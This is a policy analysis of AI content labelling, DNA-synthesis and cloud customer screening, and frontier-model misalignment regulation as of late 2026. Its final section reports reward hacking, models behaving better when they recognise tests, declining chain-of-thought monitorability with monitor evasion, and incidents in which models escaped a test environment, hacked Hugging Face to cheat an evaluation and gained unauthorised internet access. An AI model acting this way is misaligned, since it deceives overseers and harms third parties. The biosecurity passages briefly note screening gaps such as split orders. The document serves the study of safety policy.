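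South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to label the output of generative AI, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* also lists India among the countries developing or enforcing such rules.

Governments with very different political systems adopted similar labelling measures within about a year, which supports the idea that cheap, available fixes spread quickly. But governments also copy one another, and companies can reuse their marking systems across markets, so these laws are not independent tests of the cost explanation.

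### Whether viewers see the labels

A hidden mark informs the public only if a platform reads it and displays a notice. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion AI videos, using creators' own declarations, detection systems and embedded marks (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). We can't calculate what share it misses without the total number of AI videos on TikTok. Meta adds a label when it detects a standard signal or a user declares that AI was involved. YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*).

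In October 2025, before the EU rules applied, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. The metadata was intact when the newspaper uploaded the file, so the failure was in how the platforms handled it. The test used only one video, and platforms may have improved since.

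### How labels affect belief

Readers may doubt content labelled as AI-generated, even though the label only describes how it was made. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

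Labels can reduce belief in lies, but also in accurate reports produced with AI. Other experiments had different results. A European Law Blog review of the research includes cases in which people's prior beliefs about whether an image was genuine mattered much more than the label. It also mentions studies in which giving people information beforehand reduced the harm that labels did to accurate content.

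Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more truthful. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, readers considered the false headlines without warnings more believable, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. European Law Blog describes the same effect for AI labels and connects it with recent school protests in France, where people shared genuine but unrelated riot footage to blame ethnic groups for violence. Because that footage was real, it would not carry an AI label, and it might look more trustworthy next to labelled AI videos.

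This effect matters more as coverage improves. If platforms labelled 5% of synthetic videos, few viewers would take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. At 90%, viewers reasonably could, which would make the unlabelled 10% more persuasive.

Defenders of marking can reply that it also helps people other than ordinary viewers. A newspaper can check a leaked recording before publishing it, and a platform can search for copies of a fake that still carry the mark. European Law Blog cites research by Sekwenz on platforms' own records of moderation decisions, which show that they removed synthetic media or reduced its reach more often than they labelled it. A machine-readable mark could help with those decisions even if a visible label had no effect. Investigators also know that a missing mark proves little, so the implied truth effect should mislead them less than it misleads the public.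 This is the better argument for marking, but it applies only to content whose mark has survived, and finding a mark doesn't show that the content is false.

### Cost per unit of harm avoided

The earlier hypothetical label cost $1m and removed 5% of a $50m expected harm. Some invented probabilities show how the share could be that small. Suppose people who intend to deceive make 60% of their fakes with tools that add marks, 70% of those marks survive, platforms label half of the fakes whose marks survive, and the label prevents the harm in a quarter of those cases. Labelling would then remove about 5.3% of the harm, or $2.6m, at a cost of $0.38 per dollar of harm avoided.

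The result depends most on which tools deceivers use. If they switch to unmarked ones, so that only 10% of their fakes carry a mark at first, the label removes less than 1% of the harm and costs about $2.30 per dollar of harm avoided, even though its price is unchanged. The implied truth effect could also cancel the benefit. In the original example, $47.4m of harm remains after labelling, so the label would prevent no harm overall if unlabelled fakes became 5.5% more harmful.

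Labelling is probably more cost-effective against careless deception than against determined fraud. Many people who share misleading AI images use popular tools and never think about the mark. A criminal who clones a voice for a phone scam has a strong reason to avoid marks, and the victim cannot run a detector during the call.

### Level of obligation

The duty to show a visible label counts as "disclosure". Marking is harder to classify, because a law that requires marks to be robust and reliable resembles a performance standard. But according to the code, recognised benchmarks don't yet exist, so signatories test against their own and report the results. For now, marking is a disclosure duty with some features of "process and audit". It would become a performance standard if regulators set a limit, such as a maximum error rate after cropping, compression or paraphrase.

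Labelling is classified as cheap and mature, but it was not yet mature when the EU required it. Legislators adopted Article 50 in June 2024, and two years later the code's drafters still found that no single technique could meet the article's requirements for most content. The legislators required a fix that was inexpensive and partly worked, and limited the duty to what was technically feasible. Labelling therefore supports the claim that low compliance costs make a rule easier to pass more than it supports the claim that governments regulate only once a reliable countermeasure exists.

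## Customer verification for gene synthesis, cloud computing and AI services

The EU made labelling compulsory before it worked reliably. By contrast, DNA suppliers began checking orders and buyers voluntarily in the 2000s, but as of December 2026 the United States, the UK and the EU all still lack a rule requiring every supplier to do so. A new US policy will apply only to buyers with federal research funding, a proposed rule for cloud companies appears to have stalled, and AI companies largely decide for themselves whom to vet. A low cost is therefore not enough to produce a binding rule, although verification also costs more and is less mature than its long use in banking suggests.

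### What DNA suppliers check

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, then mail it to the customers. In 2002, scientists in New York State used synthetic DNA to make a working poliovirus without starting from a live one. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the result did not surprise specialists, but it changed the policy debate by showing that someone could obtain a virus from published data and commercial supplies.

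Gene synthesis suppliers screen both the order and the buyer. Software compares the order with DNA from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could contribute to a dangerous organism or toxin, the supplier looks more closely at the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. In *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) compared four sets of 2024 guidance from the US and UK governments, an industry consortium and the standards body ISO, and found broad agreement on two tiers of checks.

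| | Every customer | Customers who order a sequence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, organisation and contact details, usually checked against sanctions lists | Stronger proof, such as a video call or government ID |
| Legitimacy | – | Institution, research history, sometimes permits |
| Purpose | – | Written description of the planned use |

The answers are often hard to judge. Carter and colleagues report that customers asked about their purpose often write just "research purposes". A university email address is a convenient sign of legitimacy, but many genuine researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa use personal accounts. Few countries publish a sanctions list that a supplier can easily search, and names in non-Latin scripts produce false matches. Some respected laboratories have no formal process for approving projects, so they can't supply the biosafety officer's sign-off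 that a supplier might want.

Banks have long checked customers' identities, which supports calling identity checks mature, but that is not evidence that checks on intent are mature. Even a biologist may know little about the organism a sequence comes from, so a customer's stated purpose can be hard to assess.

### What the checks cost

There is no agreed figure for the cost of screening an order. SecureDNA, a project that started at MIT, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, both give away their screening software, but the staff who follow up on matches are expensive. Respondents to a 2020 US government consultation, including suppliers, said screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert staff did not.

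Screening becomes a bigger burden as orders get cheaper, even if the cost of screening stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the software flags 5% of orders and an expert spends half an hour reviewing each one, at a cost of $30. The average cost is then $1.50 per order, which is 0.5% of the price of a typical $300 order. If the price falls to $60, the share rises to 2.5%, and reviewing a flagged order uses up half the revenue from it.

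In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to cut this cost by checking orders automatically, without human review, against a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. Critics objected that this cheaper method would catch less than many firms' existing checks. The industry rejected it for that reason, and its proponents dropped it within months.

Suppliers also lose business. In the opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes on behalf of a DNA company that screening is costly to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down revenue. Customers also lose time. A legitimate scientist who waits a week for approval loses a week's work, which counts as "value forgone" in the cost formula.

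### What gets through

The simplest gap is a supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. A second target is for 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet both targets, some will still fail, and a determined buyer needs to find only one of them. The paper therefore also calls for policies that keep buyers from working out which suppliers are lax.

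AI has opened another gap in screening, because protein design tools can propose a new sequence that does the same job as a known protein but looks different, and most screening software searches for resemblance. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and several screening companies reported in *Science* that existing software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Updates to the software then caught most, but not all, of them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein would do, beginning with toxins because they are the easiest case. This approach is still being researched, so this part of screening may become less reliable before it improves.

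Screening orders also can't stop people from making DNA on their own benchtop synthesizers, where no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine sends it for checking. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can also alter existing DNA instead of ordering it new, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*.

Screening still stops careless or poorly informed buyers and leaves a record for investigators, but nobody has measured well what share of the risk it removes.

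### Checks on people who rent computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most people can only rent. A cloud company could therefore refuse a dangerous customer, as a DNA supplier can. But the name and payment card it already collects for billing may not show who controls the account.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would only have had to be identifiable as American.

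The burden would have depended heavily on which accounts the rule covered. Suppose, again with invented figures, that checking a customer costs $50. That is 0.005% of the bill for someone who rents $1 million of computing to train a model, but two and a half months' revenue from a foreign student with a $20-a-month account. The proposed identity checks had no minimum account size, so they would have covered the student too. A rule limited to very large rentals would cost far less in total, though customers could try to stay below its threshold by dividing the work among several providers.

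Identity checks would also miss some large customers. A foreign buyer could rent through an American front company or use a provider in another country. Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't reveal what a training run is for. Cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality, and inspecting customers' work would be much more intrusive than asking for a passport.

### Vetted access to AI services

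An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can offer some features only to vetted customers, so it doesn't have to be equally cautious with everyone. A security researcher and a criminal may ask the same question about a flaw in a program, and a company that knows nothing about its users has to refuse both or answer both.

In 2025, OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for defensive security work. Anthropic was more restrictive in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

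An ID check can be largely automatic, and Carter and colleagues note that businesses already buy such checks to verify financial and social media accounts. Choosing organisations one by one takes more staff time and excludes many people who would have used the model well. This is also partly abstention, because the company gives up most of its possible customers for as long as the restriction lasts.

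After a customer passes vetting, criminals can still steal the account or an approved employee can misuse it, so companies still need to monitor what verified customers do. Vetting also doesn't cover models that people can run without a provider account.

### What is binding in December 2026

Governments have restricted some dangerous biology for decades. US rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, cover some synthetic DNA, and export controls cover some more. In 2004 Congress made synthesising the smallpox virus without permission a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. None of these laws requires suppliers to screen every order. The smallpox ban, which is at the top of the six-level scale, included no screening requirement.

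From 2010, the United States relied on voluntary guidance for gene synthesis screening. A framework published in 2024 required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on biological research, and agencies were to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's official web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

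The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with approved software, and report flagged orders. They must also keep screening records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

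The new policy is stricter than the framework it replaced. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening software and suppliers instead of accepting self-declarations. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved software has cleared. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy counts as "process and audit" on the six-level scale, and it would move towards a performance standard if NIST required software to catch a set share of test sequences.

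But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and it leaves older benchtop machines in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted by 王, worries that a buyer could get around the length threshold by ordering shorter pieces from several suppliers. He hopes suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Federally funded researchers buy a large share of the DNA sold in the United States, so many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen them.

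Two bills in Congress would close much of this gap. Senator Tom Cotton's Senate bill, S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a combined bill in the next Congress.

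The other measures have made less progress.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
| US national policy of 2026 | Adopted, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending | Gene synthesis suppliers |
| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | In place but voluntary | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA |
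| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 and still under consideration in mid-2026 | Suppliers of risky DNA and benchtop machines |
| US cloud identity rule | Proposed in January 2024, apparently stalled | Foreign customers of US cloud companies |
| Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic | Company policy | Users of certain models and features |

The EU proposal is the most ambitious of the DNA synthesis measures outside Congress, because it would legally require screening regardless of who funds the buyer. The cloud rule's comment period ended in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

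### Explanations for the delay

Privacy matters because a DNA order can reveal what a company is inventing. Early screening software partly addressed this by letting suppliers check orders without sending the sequences to an outside database, and SecureDNA now compares orders in encrypted form. If privacy had been the main obstacle, these tools should have made a rule for DNA suppliers much easier to pass. Privacy is a more plausible obstacle in cloud computing, where finding out a customer's purpose could mean examining confidential work.

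Gammack says suppliers that don't screen may win the orders that careful companies delay or refuse, which explains why voluntary screening leaves gaps. But this competition also gives careful companies a reason to want a binding rule, and large American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would protect them, because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market.

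Competition between countries works against regulation, because if one government acts alone, its companies may lose orders to foreign suppliers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free screening system, says the complexity of the problem and the expense of regulation have deterred international action. It says free software should help governments that are reluctant to put their own companies at a disadvantage. The UK may be an example of this reluctance, since it has issued guidance but no mandate. The same reluctance hasn't stopped the European Commission from proposing a binding law.

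The change of administration explains the most recent delay well. The 2024 framework would have applied from April 2025, and its replacement will apply fully from October 2027, a delay of about two and a half years. Yet both administrations wanted screening, and the second wrote the stricter version. The change also can't explain why guidance stayed voluntary from 2010 until 2024, under presidents of both parties. The cloud proposal had support from both parties at first, too. It grew out of an order that Trump signed in January 2021, and the Biden administration took three years to turn it into a draft rule.

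The earlier delay was partly due to the work a rule would have created for the government. An official working group that first met in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update and didn't require a new system of regulators, according to Epstein and colleagues. Officials also lacked a clear definition of a dangerous sequence. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. This difficulty persisted after 2023, when the Biden order on AI asked NIST for technical specifications. NIST had not produced them by the time Trump cancelled the order. Its duties under the new policy again depend on available funding.

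The cost to companies is therefore an incomplete measure of how expensive a rule is. A check can be cheap for a supplier, but the government still has to define it, test it and catch those who skip it. Labelling posed the same problem, but EU legislators made it a legal duty first and left the details to a code of practice. American officials could have done the same for gene synthesis.

Voluntary screening may also have reduced the pressure for a law. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found widespread compliance with the guidance. Legislators had less reason to act while the main companies were already screening and there was no known attack with mail-order DNA. At the state level, Maryland considered fines of up to $1,000 a day for uncertified suppliers in 2021. A trade group objected that the matter needed federal regulation, and the bill never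 reached a floor vote. Gammack, responding to a recent California bill, is similarly concerned about a patchwork of rules, but he wants Congress to act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles.

Concern about AI seems to have changed the politics more than any fall in cost. The first federal requirement grew out of the Biden order on AI, at a time when screening had been taking up a growing share of the price of DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. Free software probably helped, but it doesn't explain AI companies' sudden interest. Screening would reduce the damage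 that someone could do with advice from an AI model, and DNA suppliers would pay for it, so AI companies have a reason to support it that has little to do with its total cost.

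## Misalignment of frontier models

Legislators have regulated misalignment even though nobody can yet check whether an AI model has the aims its developer intended. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce the risk, California requires them to publish how they manage it, and members of Congress have proposed letting the government halt a dangerous model. Legislators have no measure of alignment to write into a law, and none of the rules in force specifies how reliable a model has to be. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work in 2026, which gives the first rough evidence of what it costs to hold back a frontier model.

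### Training and its limits

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. All the leading developers use this kind of alignment training, so it meets one part of the definition of a mature mitigation, which is use at scale. It doesn't meet the other parts, because nobody knows how well it works on the most capable models and there is no agreed way to check.

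Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever a program passes its tests. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program or by making the tests pass without repairing anything. If the scorer can't tell the two apart, training strengthens both habits. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI calls the second habit reward hacking and expects it to become a more serious risk as models gain abilities such as cyberattack. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, models also get better at reward hacking as they become more capable.

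OpenAI says it is improving the systems that score its models' behaviour and training the models to be more honest about what they have done. These measures can reduce the misbehaviour that the scoring systems detect, but they don't establish how a model would act in situations its training never included.

### How much a clean test proves

If a model completes 10,000 independent test tasks without misbehaving, we can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave up to about 300 times a day. The test also doesn't measure how serious those failures would be.

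The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but some models can distinguish the two. If this one recognised 9,000 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,000 would be informative, and the limit would rise to 3,000 failures a day. The developer can't easily find out which tests the model recognised, so it doesn't know which limit applies. Some car manufacturers cheated on emissions tests with cars that behaved differently on a test rig than on the road. An engineer can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but has no comparable instrument for measuring a model's aims.

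### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Another AI system can read these steps and flag any that contain a plan to break a rule. This monitoring is the closest thing developers have to a direct view of what a model is trying to do. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

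Monitoring has since become less reliable at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed the model to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the problem is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

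The same overview also reports that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. However, an improvement in recorded behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when monitoring has become less reliable. In an invented example, an old model breaks a restriction 100 times and monitors catch 90 of the violations, while a new model breaks it 50 times and monitors catch 30. Known violations fall by two-thirds, but undetected violations double from 10 to 20.

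Research could still make alignment cheaper. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that run alignment experiments themselves. These systems could ease the shortage of human alignment researchers. They should help most with experiments that have a clear score, but no such score exists for whether a model has the right aims. People who relied on the results would also have to trust the AI systems that produced them.

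### The July intrusion and later incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They also hacked four other services that the company has not named, according to Fortune (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, OpenAI said the models had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

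The models attempted advanced hacking because the evaluation prompted them to. But the exercise was not supposed to reach real companies' systems, and the developer failed to contain it. The intrusion is good evidence that a capable model can pursue a high score in ways nobody authorised, but much weaker evidence about whether models would seek power or resist control in ordinary use.

Before July, OpenAI monitored its riskiest training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities.

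On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). It also planned to publish such reports regularly (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). Later that month a research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

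These numbers show how much misalignment went unreported before OpenAI looked for it. Because OpenAI was looking harder, the numbers aren't evidence that misalignment is becoming more common. Outsiders still depend heavily on what the developer chooses to fix and disclose. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

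### What the pauses cost

Misalignment has no dependable technical fix, so the cost of reducing it is partly the cost of holding models back. Developers held models back several times in 2026, and the US government once forced one of them to do so.

| Episode in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Customers' access | 12 to 30 June |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
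| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The whole run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI after the September incident | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic's delay to a recent model | Part of its pre-training | Not disclosed |

The June dates come from The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and the length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

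OpenAI says that securing its research environments has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a price on them. The only useful figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. A company that spent $1bn on that activity would pay another $200m to monitor it. Anthropic's misuse classifiers add only about 1% to the computing used for customers' traffic. The two systems do different jobs, and OpenAI says its overhead varies substantially between workloads, but the difference suggests that monitoring a model is much more expensive than screening its users.

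Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $500m and removes 1% of the risk of a disaster. Under the formula for cost per dollar of harm avoided, the pause is worthwhile only if the expected harm is at least $50bn, such as a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster or a 10% chance of a $500bn one. As with the hypothetical $20m safeguard, whether the pause is worthwhile depends on the estimated chance of disaster.

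The pauses were also a mild form of abstention. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the August hold, and customers could still use its older models. It used both pauses to strengthen its safeguards, so their cost includes safety work as well as delay. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited weeks for a newer model. We can learn something from this about the cost of delaying a model, but very little about the cost of never releasing one.

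Permanent abstention became a serious question in November. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and disagree about whether the problem can be fixed, so Mills's report is better evidence of disagreement inside the companies than of how dangerous the models are.

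A developer that keeps a model internal loses only some of its benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking tools Lean and Mathlib said they had verified it. But much of the risk also remains. The July intrusion involved unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A ban on release would therefore cost less than a ban on training, but it might also remove much less of the risk.

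### Where the commercial interest in alignment ends

A cement company earns nothing from capturing carbon dioxide unless a government charges for emissions or pays for capture, but an AI company can earn more from a model that does what its customers want. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* mentions coding agents that ran destructive commands on companies' live data without authorisation. Few customers would keep paying for such an agent, so its developer has a reason to fix it even if the law doesn't require it. The Second Thoughts essay's prediction that safe AI will never become the cheaper choice is too pessimistic for this everyday kind of misalignment.

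Developers have less incentive to prevent harm that doesn't fall on their customers. During one experiment, a model attacked Hugging Face, which hadn't bought it. Customers also can't reward a developer for preventing failures they would never notice. They will notice a missing database, but not that a model behaves well mainly when there are signs that someone will check.

Developers can also profit from designs that make oversight harder. GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which a model repeats some of its internal calculations instead of writing out every step. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra than by the prospect of other companies copying the method and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki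 to lead efforts to set an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. If only one company gave up the efficiency, it would lose ground to its rivals.

Pachocki called in November for limits on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, according to Exame, but his proposal did not commit OpenAI or anyone else to stop. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic answered that it might hold back "even when it costs us", but doing so is harder now that the company has public shareholders.

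### Laws in force or about to apply

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53's main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500m. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets a maximum penalty of $1m per violation.

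The law covers misalignment almost by name. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1bn of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. But the definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Developers might not have to report an intrusion like July's, which began in a test and injured nobody.

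SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It has a process element because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, though they can write modest ones. The state doesn't require an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10bn, a $3m penalty is 0.03% of a year's sales.

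Illinois's SB 315 is a third state frontier safety law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, grouped it with the California and New York laws and said a federal bill would replace all three with national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. Disclosure duties put the Illinois law on the same level as the other two, and compulsory outside audits would raise it to "process and audit".

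EU law requires more than these disclosures. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to the same maximum as for breaches of the labelling duties.

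A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. Signatories must set out in advance what level of risk they would accept, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and proceed with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers many of the same topics, with sections on loss of control, critical safety incidents and external reporting.

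The rule about acceptable risk resembles a performance standard, except that the developer sets the standard. Two companies could test similar models, reach opposite conclusions about release, and both comply. The EU duty therefore falls under "process and audit". It began to apply a year before the EU's labelling duties, and California's SB 53 began to apply seven months before the state's labelling duties.

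The US government had no comparable law in December 2026, but it did have a voluntary agreement that was not legally binding. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

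The government can still act abruptly, as it did in June when export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks. This amounted to a temporary prohibition. But the controls were not a rule about misalignment, and a developer could not have avoided them by showing that its model was aligned.

### Proposals before and after July

Early in the year, federal politics blocked a modest Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in February and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Publishing a plan costs a large developer very little, so cost is a poor explanation for the bill's defeat.

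In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft federal law. Roll Call reports that it would have required developers with more than $500m in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1m a day for violations. The frameworks would have had to cover the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Legislators were therefore concerned about loss of control before the Hugging Face intrusion. Safety groups objected mainly to a clause that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

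OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. It would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Two days is too short to write such a bill, so the intrusion explains how the bill was received better than it explains what the bill contains.

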